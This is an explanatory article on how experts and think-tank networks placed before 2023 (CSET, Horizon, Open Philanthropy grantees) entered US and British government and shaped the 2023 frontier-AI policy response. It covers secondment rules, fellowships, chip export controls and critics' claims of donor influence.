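# The policy experts and networks in place before 2023 and their part in the 2023 response to AI risk

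## What governments did in 2023 and how outside experts get into government

In 2023 several governments adopted their first policies for frontier AI. The term, which spread that year, refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, whose dangerous abilities may be hard to foresee. At the start of the year, neither the United States nor Britain had an official body for testing such models. By November both had announced one, Britain had hosted an international summit on the subject, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The political interest behind these steps dates largely from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

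Many of the people who wrote and helped carry out the new policies had worked on advanced-AI policy before 2023, in government, think tanks, universities or fellowship programmes. Observers disagree about how much of the response was due to these pre-positioned people. Some credit them with making a fast response possible. Others think one donor's network steered the agenda. A third group mainly credits heads of government, AI companies and newcomers, and a fourth mainly credits civil-rights researchers whose earlier work the new agenda pushed aside.

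### The response in dates

- April 2023: Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.
- 21 July: seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content.
- 13 September: Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings of senators with executives, researchers and advocates.
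- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1 and 2 November: Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on frontier risks.
- November: Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

AI safety institutes are technical government bodies that evaluate advanced models and have no regulatory powers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace this kind of body to Britain, whose taskforce became the first one, but do not address why other governments copied it. The European Union started earlier but moved more slowly. It began designing its AI law in 2021 and opened its AI Office in 2024.

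Experts already in place before 2023 might explain the speed of this response, its content or its staffing, but each explanation needs its own evidence. A prime minister can order a taskforce within a week without having read a policy paper. A researcher who never held a government post can supply an idea used in a government order. Long-time specialists can also fill an office and carry out decisions that politicians made before they arrived. Much of the dispute over 2023 comes from treating evidence about staffing (who worked where and who funded them) as evidence about content.

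### Routes into government

Outside experts can enter government by routes that differ a good deal in how much power they give and how visible they are. The table gives the usual terms of each route. A person on secondment works temporarily for government while still employed by an outside organization.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | Government | The president, minister or agency head | US: senior appointees file public financial reports. Britain: an annual list of special advisers and their pay bands |
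| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | Agency, home employer or both | Host agency | Written agreement held by the agency; a financial report only if the position calls for one |
| Congressional fellowship (US) | Outside sponsor | Host office | Senate: source and amount of pay. House: no report |
| Secondment (Britain) | Department, home employer or both | Host department | Interests declared to the department, with little routine publication |
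| Advisory board | Government pays expenses and sometimes a fee | The official or minister who convenes it | US: membership and most records are public; members' finances usually are not |
| Testimony | Witness or employer | Nobody, though the committee picks its witnesses | US House: federal grants and foreign-government money, but not private donations |
| Informal drafting | Drafter's employer | Nobody in government | None, unless lobbying law applies |

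The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 is the American law on secondment into federal agencies. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guidance page from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sets out the procedure. An agency that wants to borrow someone from a nonprofit first certifies that the nonprofit qualifies, meaning that one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. The agency, the person and the home employer then sign a written agreement on duties, pay and each side's share of the cost. The agency may bear all, some or none of the cost. OPM does not have to approve the agreement.

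An assignment lasts up to two years, with up to two more by agreement. The person must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer, and under the current regulations (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*), the assignment ends automatically if that employment ends. The arrangement therefore requires the outside tie that critics object to. Some assignees take a temporary federal appointment, while others come "on detail" and stay on their employer's payroll. They may lead projects, but they may not rate or discipline federal staff.

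The government may still fund an expert who is employed by an outside institution. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, became a White House adviser on AI under the IPA. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) established from files released under freedom-of-information law that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Examiner he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

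Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to assignees, but it covers only some of the concerns raised about them. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law's central provision bars officials from taking part in a "particular matter" in which they or their employer have a financial interest. An inspector general found such a conflict at the housing department, where an assignee ran the division that wrote rules for the bodies her home institution represented. The provision doesn't cover broad policy that affects a large and diverse group, and a good deal of AI policy is of that kind. A funder's conviction about what matters in AI is also not a financial interest. An assignee can therefore comply fully with the law and still bring a network's outlook into government, which is what critics mostly fear.

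Central oversight is limited. Since 1997 agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM, so counting the AI specialists among the assignees means checking each agency separately. In 2022 assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation. Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the practice in January 2023, after press reports that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was helping to fund such jobs. Cui and colleagues want closer supervision of senior assignees but defend the practice, arguing that agencies short of technical staff often have no other way to get them.

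### Which rules cover fellows in Congress

Press accounts have described the IPA as allowing more than its text does. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that the act lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". The article gave the example of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in policy jobs. Fortune (2023) repeated the claim within days.

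The claim is right about federal agencies but looks wrong about Capitol Hill. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States*, lists the bodies that count as a "Federal agency". From the legislative branch, it includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and some other support bodies, but no committees or offices of senators or House members. OPM can add "similar agencies", and a lawyer might try to argue that a Senate office qualifies, but the current regulations only repeat the statutory list.

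Congress admits fellows under its own ethics rules instead. Both chambers forbid private subsidy of official work but make an exception for fellowships. The House ban dates from 1977, when a commission concluded that private parties could not properly pay for the House's official business. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022) reprints a 1990 letter that allows outside-paid fellows as a limited exception, provided that the programme chiefly educates the fellow and gives special interests no "undue advantage". The letter does not mention the IPA. The Senate's exception, in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, rests on Senate Rule 38 and has the same educational condition. A Senate Ethics Committee guide (2021) expressly includes people sponsored by a foundation.

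The sponsor pays the fellow, and the host office directs the fellow's work. TechCongress is a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, and its *How to host a fellow* explains that host offices may not contribute to the stipend and that supervisors need not report back. Horizon also pays salary and benefits while the host organisation directs all the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and the hosts decide whether to take them.

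The educational condition doesn't fit easily with the work fellows do. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, advertised the forerunner of the Horizon fellowship and listed "drafting legislation" among its congressional tasks. Offices have reason to welcome the help, since House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings Institution count cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a study by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight.

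Senate Rule 41, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires a supervisor to report who pays a fellow and how much, at the start of the placement, every quarter and at the end. POGO compared the filed forms with a directory of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and found that only 42 percent of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had even one of the required forms on file. The House requires no such report. Even a complete Senate form may reveal little, because it has to name the fellowship body but not its donors. A missing or uninformative form is therefore weak evidence of concealment, but it does mean that lists of fellows usually have to come from the sponsors.

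Neither chamber's rules settle the question that Horizon's critics raise. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of an outside funder. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may join the Science Committee's staff if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. That test is much harder to apply to a foundation whose interest is a view about which risks deserve attention than to a firm. Tim Stretton of POGO, which itself sponsors congressional fellows, told Politico that fellows should keep off any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Under Stretton's standard, an AI fellow whose funder cares about AI policy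 could do hardly any of the work the office wanted a fellow for.

Informal drafting leaves the least public record. Senate offices may accept memoranda and "legislative language" that outsiders volunteer, though staff may not direct an outside group to do Senate work. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, circulated by email a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final. If the email had not reached a reporter, it would have been very hard to explain any later resemblance between the proposal and a bill from public records.

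### The main organisations

Some of the bodies below mainly produce research. Others are talent pipelines, which find people, train them and place them in policy jobs.

| Organisation | Founded | Country | Purpose | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005; closed 2024 | Britain | Oxford research on humanity's long-term prospects and risks | Papers; former staff in policy posts |
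| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018, within FHI; separate since 2021 | Britain | Research and training in AI governance | Papers; advice; alumni |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Britain | Cambridge research on extinction and collapse | Advice; evidence to Parliament |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | US | Georgetown think tank on technology and security | Appointment; IPA; testimony |
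| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | US | National-security think tank | Appointment; testimony |
| RAND | 1948 | US | Policy research, much of it for government | Contract research; testimony |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 2019–20 | Britain | Policy advice on extreme risks | Direct advice to officials |
| TechCongress | 2015 | US | Places technologists in Congress | Congressional fellowship |
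| AAAS fellowships | 1973 | US | Place scientists in government | Fellowships in Congress and agencies |
| Horizon | 2022 | US | Places AI and biotechnology specialists | Fellowships in Congress, agencies and think tanks |

Horizon's first fellows were in place before ChatGPT was released. Applications to its forerunner programme closed in September 2021, and Open Philanthropy announced a first class of only 15 fellows, who took up posts in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in 2022. The AAAS programme had by then been sending scientists to Washington for almost half a century, so experts paid by outside organisations were familiar in Senate offices long before frontier AI became a concern.

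### Two ideas from political science, and a test

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Specialists work on their favourite solutions for years while nobody in power is interested. Then a crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which a ready proposal can be attached to a newly urgent problem. If 2023 was such a window, its policies should resemble earlier papers, and ideas that nobody had worked out in advance should have lost out. Participants did feel the time pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that people expected a single chance at legislation before Congress lost interest. But Kingdon's account fits two rival stories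 equally well, because anyone with a text ready can use a window, and civil-rights researchers had texts ready too.

In the journal *International Organization* in 1992, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that officials turn to such people when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and that the experts' influence lasts if they gain posts inside government. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, he had found the strongest measures in countries where marine scientists and ecologists had gained such posts. It is debatable whether the specialists in frontier AI risk fit the definition. They shared beliefs and an aim, but other AI researchers disputed their account of the dangers, which Deborah Raji of Berkeley called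 "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Many of the specialists also shared a funder, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of the funding. "Expert network" is a looser term for people in different organisations who are linked by employers, funders, papers or meetings, and it does not imply that they agree.

Showing that someone shaped a decision takes more than a job title. It depends on whether the person was in place before 30 November 2022, whether the later official text matches what they had already written, and whether there was another likely source, such as a company, a lobby or an existing government plan. It also depends on what the officials who took the decision say. A close match between dated documents is the best evidence about content because it does not rely on anyone's memory, but both documents may draw on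 the same earlier source. Officials' recollections need more caution, because officials have reasons both to share credit and to deny that outsiders led them.

A case that POGO found in Senate records, from well before the debate over AI, illustrates how hard it is to trace a fellow's influence on legislation. Early in 2016 Benjamin Reinke joined the staff of the Senate energy committee as a fellow, with $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society. The energy bill that the Senate passed that April provided for public-private work on reactor prototypes, similar to what the society's published positions supported, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Reinke by name. Reinke clearly contributed to the bill, but nobody outside the committee can say which provisions would have been different without him, because the sections he worked on are not public, the society also lobbied directly for nuclear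 provisions, and 516 organisations reported lobbying on the bill.

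## The view that people already in office made a fast response possible

Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown researcher who advised President Biden on AI, has given the fullest statement of this view in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview. He says that when he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021, they were already convinced that computing power decides how quickly AI improves. The colleagues he names are Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. Senior officials were busy with covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard the group out and gave it "a lot of rope". In October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Buchanan is proud that some of the biggest measures came "before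 the whole world woke up".

The group's confidence rested largely on research from 2020. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded the AI company Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May, was further evidence that large investments in training produced better models. That summer Buchanan argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. When he later made a point in a White House meeting, someone replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the people in the room dealt in practice. He concluded that the slow part was getting the government to act, not developing the ideas, since he and others had written about the subject in 2019 and 2020 and "the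 theory was worked out long before".

This view consists of two claims. The first is that when presidents and ministers began asking about AI, officials who understood it already held posts, had allies and had made some policy. The second is that these officials had proposals that they or their colleagues had written years earlier. The second claim is easier to check because the papers are dated.

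### A commission and two think tanks

The papers came from a network that had formed around national security and China. Much of it met in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body that Congress created in the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. According to the *Preface* to its final report, the commission's mandate included American competitiveness, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. The commissioners began work in spring 2019 and finished their report in March 2021. They attached drafts of legislation and executive orders to help officials act quickly. Congress had already adopted several of their earlier recommendations in the defence act for 2021.

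Members of Congress and cabinet secretaries nominated the 15 commissioners. NSCAI lists Eric Schmidt as chair and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Jason Matheny as members. Richard Burr, a Republican senator, nominated Matheny. The technology industry had people on the commission from the start, so it is hard to credit the commission's work to think-tank experts alone.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence, had ties to the commission. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, wrote the foreword to a CNAS blueprint for American leadership in AI. Paul Scharre of CNAS appears as an outside contributor in NSCAI's *Staff List*. In an article for *Foreign Policy*, CNAS (2019) called for a national AI strategy and cited the commission's interim report, published a month earlier.

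The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown in January 2019, funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Matheny, its founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. He wanted CSET to do more than publish, and *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) lists preparing "a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats" for new technologies as one of CSET's aims.

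CSET's early staff came both from government and from organizations working on AI, according to biographies that CSET published for an event around Biden's inauguration. Andrew Imbrie had written speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry, and Melissa Flagg had overseen research policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, and Remco Zwetsloot, now the director of the Horizon fellowship, had worked at OpenAI. Toner and Zwetsloot also had ties to GovAI, the Oxford centre on AI governance.

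Talent and chips were two of CSET's first subjects. Zwetsloot studied where AI researchers train and settle. In the *Technology Protection* chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners cited one of his papers while arguing against a broad break in research ties with China. They wrote that 85 to 90 percent of top Chinese doctoral students stay in the United States after graduating.

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, starts from the premise that developers need specialised chips to train leading models at a tolerable cost, and that no country can make those chips on its own. The hardest machines to replace are photolithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced kind, and it shares the market for the next best kind with Japan's Nikon. Khan thought China very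 unlikely to build competitive tools within a decade. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all withheld their equipment, Chinese factories could eventually make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, while leading AI chips were at 16 nanometres or smaller. The drawbacks he listed were lost sales, toolmakers moving to countries without controls, and Chinese retaliation. Governments already required export licences for such machines but often granted them, so he suggested a presumption of denial.

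Fifteen months later the commission recommended that the same three countries adopt a presumption of denial for the same two kinds of machine. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the proposal is so specific and the two groups of people overlapped so much. Matheny was a commissioner, Imbrie was an outside contributor, and one of the commission's interns was named Alexander Mann, as was Khan's co-author on CSET's longer report *AI Chips*. So for chipmaking equipment, dated documents support Buchanan's claim about early theory.

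But the political will to use technology controls against Chinese companies was older. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra himself says "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei.

### From Georgetown to the White House

To prepare for either result of the 2020 election, CSET staff gave briefing papers to officials in both the Biden and Trump camps and published them that September. They then built on the papers when they advised the incoming administration to work with allies, use targeted export controls and keep attracting foreign researchers.

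After Biden won, several of the people behind this advice went into government. The commission issued its final recommendations at the start of March 2021. CSET announced Matheny's move to the White House on 8 March, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). Four days later, Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021). Matheny held three titles at once, across the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. According to a news report on CSET's website, he would now help oversee changes that his commission had just proposed.

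Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow who had co-written a report on working with allies on AI, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Khan, a former technology lawyer with a master's degree in physics, joined the NSC as a director. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, listed him as a visiting professor while he worked at the White House. That resembles an assignment from an outside employer, but the title alone doesn't show who paid him. He later became the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile published by IFP, the think tank where he now works. CSET also placed Will Hunt, a research analyst, at the Commerce Department under a personnel agreement.

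McGuire fits the pattern less well. He was a career official who had been the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia before he became the commission's research director, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies*. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chris McGuire* dates his senior NSC post to 2022–2024. He may have reached the White House earlier, since he also worked in its science office, but Buchanan's account of the five arriving together in 2021 is probably slightly simplified. It also omits McGuire's civil service background.

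The best documented appointment is Buchanan's. The IPA files that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 show that Matheny hired him. Buchanan was then running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his pay, so taxpayers, rather than CSET's donors, paid for his White House work. He served first as an NSC director and then as special adviser on AI, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

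The Examiner presents the hire as a possible conflict of interest. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz had complained to agencies in 2024 that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

The dates are evidence against the part of this charge about the company. Khan made his case for controls in December 2019, more than a year before Anthropic raised that money, and the letter of support the Examiner cites is from 2025. The paper also concedes that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them. The files are much better evidence about hiring, because they show a think tank's founder recruiting a colleague from that think tank soon after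 taking office.

There was a practical reason to recruit that way. The commission had found that the Commerce, Treasury and State departments all lacked the technical staff to design controls on technology such as AI. More than two years after Congress told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed new controls, the department had not named any. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggested to Buchanan that the chip controls had depended on expert appointees, and asked how the government could build that expertise itself. Buchanan called the government's own understanding of new technology "nascent", though it improved while he was there.

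### How long the chip controls took

Even with these people in place, the decision was slow. On 8 June 2021 the White House published a supply chain review that recommended targeted export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports* (2021). The controls came 16 months later. In between, agencies argued over them, and Sullivan committed the United States in a September 2022 speech to keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

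Buchanan wanted tougher rules sooner, but he defends some of the delay. The government was cutting off the world's most populous country from an important technology, at the expense of Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks it is fair for such a proposal to have "a gauntlet to run".

The final rule also went beyond the early papers. Khan's 2019 plan would have left China dependent on imports of American and allied chips. The commission wanted to restrict finished AI chips only to prevent their use in human-rights violations. The October 2022 rule restricted China's direct access to the most advanced chips, according to the legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*. The two policies are compatible, since a cut-off only hurts a country that depends on the supply. But "the theory was worked out" describes the controls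 on chipmaking machines better than those on chips. The experts had not settled the technical details either. Buchanan now says that in 2022 they should have used the measure of chip performance they adopted in 2023.

Matheny, who had recruited one of the policy's main advocates, left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule came out. By then the policy could evidently go ahead without him.

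### From China and military AI to frontier risk

Before ChatGPT, CSET's staff mostly spoke to Congress about competition. Matheny described America's advantages in AI to the House Budget Committee in September 2020. Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on strategic competition with China, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny at CSET, told the Senate Intelligence Committee about China's drive for technological self-sufficiency, according to his CSET profile, *Dewey Murdick*.

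Both think tanks also wrote about safety, usually as a military problem. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET prepared in 2020 in consultation with a Democratic and a Republican member of Congress, warns that countries rushing to deploy "untested and poorly understood systems" could cause accidents and unintended escalation. Scharre argued in a 2020 CNAS publication that AI systems have significant safety and security weaknesses and that America and its allies should build norms for their military use.

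A reader in 2023 would have recognised most of this, but the likely source of harm had changed. In the 2020 papers it was an army rushing to match its rival, while much of the concern in 2023 was about companies whose general-purpose models might help someone make a biological weapon.

Some members of the network had probably been thinking about very powerful AI all along. GCRI, FLI and CHAI, three groups that work on catastrophic risk and AI safety, sent the commission joint advice in September 2020 (*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, 2020). Several former commission staff later wrote that many of their team had followed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, since the commission's "early days" (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, *AGI Will Arrive in Three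 Ways*, 2024). Their recollection is weaker evidence than the 2020 submission, because by the time they wrote it an early interest in AGI had become something to be proud of.

Khan thanked Jeff Alstott, among others, for help with his 2019 paper. Alstott is the researcher who circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. The same small circle discussed chips in 2019 and frontier models in 2023. But the acknowledgement doesn't show what Alstott thought about frontier risk in 2019, and the paper is about China's access to chips.

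After Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, CSET published a tracker of its provisions and deadlines. Its staff then began a series of articles pointing officials to CSET research that might help them carry out the order, starting with the section on AI safety and security. In another article, CSET's biology specialists explained what the order meant for biotechnology and read it as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major part of AI safety. CSET could do this quickly because biotechnology had been one of its subjects from early on, and the main change for these specialists in 2023 was a new audience.

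The larger question does seem to have been new at CNAS, or at least not fully studied. Nearly three years after the executive order, CNAS (2026) introduced a report on AGI and US-China rivalry by saying the question had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

Buchanan gives one clear example of an old idea revived when an opportunity arose. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in Las Vegas to test whether machines could play a hacking game, and they did much worse than the best humans. When the White House was looking for AI initiatives in 2023, Buchanan pushed for a new version using modern machine learning. DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025 as the AI Cyber Challenge. The case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but the programme was modest compared with an executive order, and it dealt with finding software flaws rather than with dangerous models.

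### How much the view can explain

Most of the testimony for this view comes from the people it credits. Buchanan says events have proved his 2021 beliefs right, and he discloses in the interview that he now advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Outsiders have praised the officials too. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the 2022 controls a "bold act of bureaucratic foresight". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point in the Council's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, noting that few people outside the AI laboratories then believed in scaling. His praise is not fully independent, since McGuire now works at the Council too. Khan's 2019 paper and Buchanan's 2020 article are stronger evidence, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit later events.

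The officials foresaw the importance of computing power, which a person can believe in without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. Buchanan says that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and that officials first justified them by the use of such chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. The public case also included China's surveillance of its citizens. Buchanan insists that the stated reasons were true and sufficient. Even if the officials' real worry was powerful AI, these were the reasons that other agencies had to accept. The controls are therefore good evidence that a few well-informed officials could push through an expensive policy against a large company's wishes, but weak evidence that they had a policy on frontier safety ready for 2023.

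The timing is also a problem for this view. Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan took up their posts in 2021, and the chip rule took until late 2022. The much broader executive order came only eleven months after ChatGPT. Their expertise was present throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the government moved faster. Public attention and the interest of the president and his senior staff had changed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the chip rule imposed an immediate loss on a powerful industry and most of the executive order did not. The officials may also have saved time in 2023 because they had already spent two years persuading Sullivan and learning how agencies block things. Buchanan says he had once imagined that someone, perhaps the president, simply makes a decision and then it happens.

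Even a group of five could matter a good deal. Buchanan argues that technical knowledge carries unusual weight in this field because so few officials have it, and the chip supply chain may be the most complicated on earth. But the five needed the consent of people who knew less and ranked higher, and Buchanan repeatedly credits Sullivan, the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and the president with giving it. He also says that Matheny used to ask how many other opportunities like chips the government was missing. Buchanan doubts there was another on that scale, though officials later did something similar with biological equipment. If he is right, chips were an unusually favourable case for this kind of influence.

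Buchanan thinks that the facts have mostly prevailed, and that both parties increasingly accept the controls despite Nvidia's lobbying. But according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bypassed the bureaucracy by making deals directly with President Trump. A former official who had served under both presidents told the magazine that export controls "aren't in vogue".

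## The view that one donor's network steered the agenda

Buchanan describes a handful of officials who had understood AI early, but critics see many of the same people as part of a network that one foundation funded. Open Philanthropy launched CSET, gave the head of RAND millions of dollars to spend as he saw fit, and set up the fellowship that became Horizon. It also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter in May 2023 warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on the company's board. A senator in 2023 might have read the letter, questioned a think-tank witness and consulted a fellow without realising that their opinions were not independent.

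The critics argue that a shared funder was enough to turn attention from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy, to a catastrophe that it might cause in the future. Their account doesn't require anyone to have lied or taken orders. They add that the leading AI companies stood to gain from this shift, because rules on products already in use would have constrained them more than rules on future risks.

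A donor can pick people who already share its concerns, get people to say things they would not otherwise have said, and change what a government decides. Critics tend to move from claiming one of these to claiming the next without new evidence. Grant notices and job advertisements are good evidence of whom a donor picked, but much weaker evidence of what those people would have said, or what governments would have done, without the money.

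### The grants and the company ties

The CSET figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* is the source for the last RAND gift. The dates of two other gifts come from *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, both published by Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is the source for the OpenAI and CNAS grants and the date of the biosecurity gift.

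| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching the think tank |
| CNAS | Several, one in 2020 | Politico gives none | Studying dangers of advanced AI; the 2020 grant went to Paul Scharre |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years | General support |
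| First fellowship cohort | January 2022 | $2.9 million | Training and placing 15 fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | A policy training programme and a research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre and a research fund |

Press accounts usually put CSET's 2021 funding at $42 million, while Open Philanthropy lists $38.92 million. The higher figure appears in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. The total passes $100 million with either figure. Politico reported $10 million for the biosecurity gift, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million. The foundation also funded GovAI. Politico extended its charge to Britain, saying that researchers close to effective altruism dominated policy on advanced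 AI there.

Grants from the Hewlett Foundation are the main exception to CSET's dependence on this one donor, though a small one. According to the foundation's grant notice, *Georgetown University*, it gave $2 million in 2019 to CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity and added $3 million in 2022. Buchanan, the best-known official to come out of CSET, had led that programme, which was the part of CSET with the clearest second source of money.

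Only some of the ties to companies could make anyone richer. Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI was a grant and brought no shares. Money also flowed the other way. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was an investment that would gain value if the company did well. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy and was directing its AI strategy in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny, by then head of RAND, joined the trust that Anthropic had set up to oversee its long-term mission, as what RAND called a "financially disinterested trustee".

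Politico understated the overlap in Luke Muehlhauser's roles. For Open Philanthropy, he investigated the two largest CSET grants, recommended the April and October gifts to RAND, and was the programme officer for the fellowship. In 2023 he was also one of four members of Anthropic's board. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company, but he was still helping to govern it while choosing which experts on AI policy to fund.

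### How the foundation's fellowship became Horizon

Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave his version of Horizon's origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for CSET in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and there were few training programmes he could send them to. He had no nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's funder, agreed to host a trial. After one round, he launched Horizon as a separate organisation.

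Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start and that Horizon turns away donors who want specific policy outcomes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy. The share was probably large, since Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

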